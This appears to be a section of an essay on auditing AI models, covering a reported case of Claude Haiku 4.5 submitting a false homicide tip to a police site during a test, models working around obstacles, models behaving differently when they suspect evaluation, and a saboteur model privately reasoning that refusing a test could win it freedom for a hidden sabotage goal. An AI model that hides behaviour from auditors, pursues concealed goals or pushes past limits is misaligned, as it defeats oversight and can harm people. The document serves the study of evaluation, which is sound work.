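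One incident involved a false tip to the police. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly 12 weeks later. They put the delay at two months and called it unacceptable.

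Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the test's instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms in general. Whoever wrote the instructions had thought about harmful actions on websites but not about this one.

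Developers can turn an incident into a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In a separate collection of case studies, Anthropic argues that concrete examples, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, let evaluators measure threats that had been abstract.

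### Whether past incidents predict the next threat

Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. An auditor who had studied the break-ins of summer 2026 could have guessed that Claude would also push past restrictions on ordinary websites, but would have been much less likely to guess that this would involve a murder inquiry. In this short record, earlier incidents were a better guide to the kind of problem that came next than to its details.

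Incidents are a worse guide to deliberately hidden behaviour. An incident becomes known when somebody notices an odd action and can trace it to a model, so an auditor who relied on incidents would mostly learn about behaviour that nobody had tried to hide. The false tip left a record on a public website and still went unnoticed for weeks. The politician's chatbot would leave no record except private conversations with people who already held extreme views, who would have little reason to complain.

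Incidents also become less informative once developers respond to them. A developer can train a new model on situations like the last incident, and the model may then do well on tests of those situations without behaving better elsewhere.

As an invented example, suppose that past incidents cover half of the probability of the next serious threat (nobody knows the real share) and that an audit catches 95% of the threats it covers. The audit then has about a 48% chance of catching the next serious threat. Catching 99% of covered threats would raise this only to about 50%, while extending the tests to cover 60% of the probability, with the same 95% catch rate, would raise it to 57%.

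### Models that suspect a test

An auditor who knows exactly what to look for may still fail if the model recognises the audit and behaves differently. Test awareness seems to be increasing. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to judge whether a model treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a significant choice. It judged that this happened in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

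These percentages measure different things, and neither measures how often a model conceals bad behaviour. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for not reporting how test awareness changes what the model does, or even in which direction.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *q* again be the behaviour's firing rate, and *s* the chance that the model treats a conversation as a test and suppresses the behaviour. An informed auditor then sees the behaviour in a share *q*(1 − *s*) of conversations. If *q* is 70%, the auditor needs three conversations for a 95% chance of detection when *s* is zero, six when *s* is 43%, and 106 when *s* is 96%.

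This assumes that the model's suspicion varies at random from one conversation to the next. If something in the auditor's method always reveals the test, more conversations will not help. Detailed knowledge of a threat could make the test easier to recognize, because a scene that meets every condition of an unusual trigger may look staged. Developers have an advantage because they can base their tests on real use of their models.

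Test awareness can also make behaviour look worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, and gave poor reasons for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that the attack would harm real people, so a developer could be wrong to dismiss such attacks as harmless misunderstandings. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

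Later models behaved better in the same kind of test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from more awareness of being tested. Auditors could not tell which explanation is right by looking only at the models' actions.

In one case from Treutlein and colleagues' game, the action alone would have misled the auditor. An employee claimed emergency authority and ordered one of the saboteurs to release another AI model outside the company. The saboteur checked the claim, found no such authority and refused, as a well-behaved model should. But in its private reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that if the request was a test, refusing might earn it more freedom to pursue that goal later.
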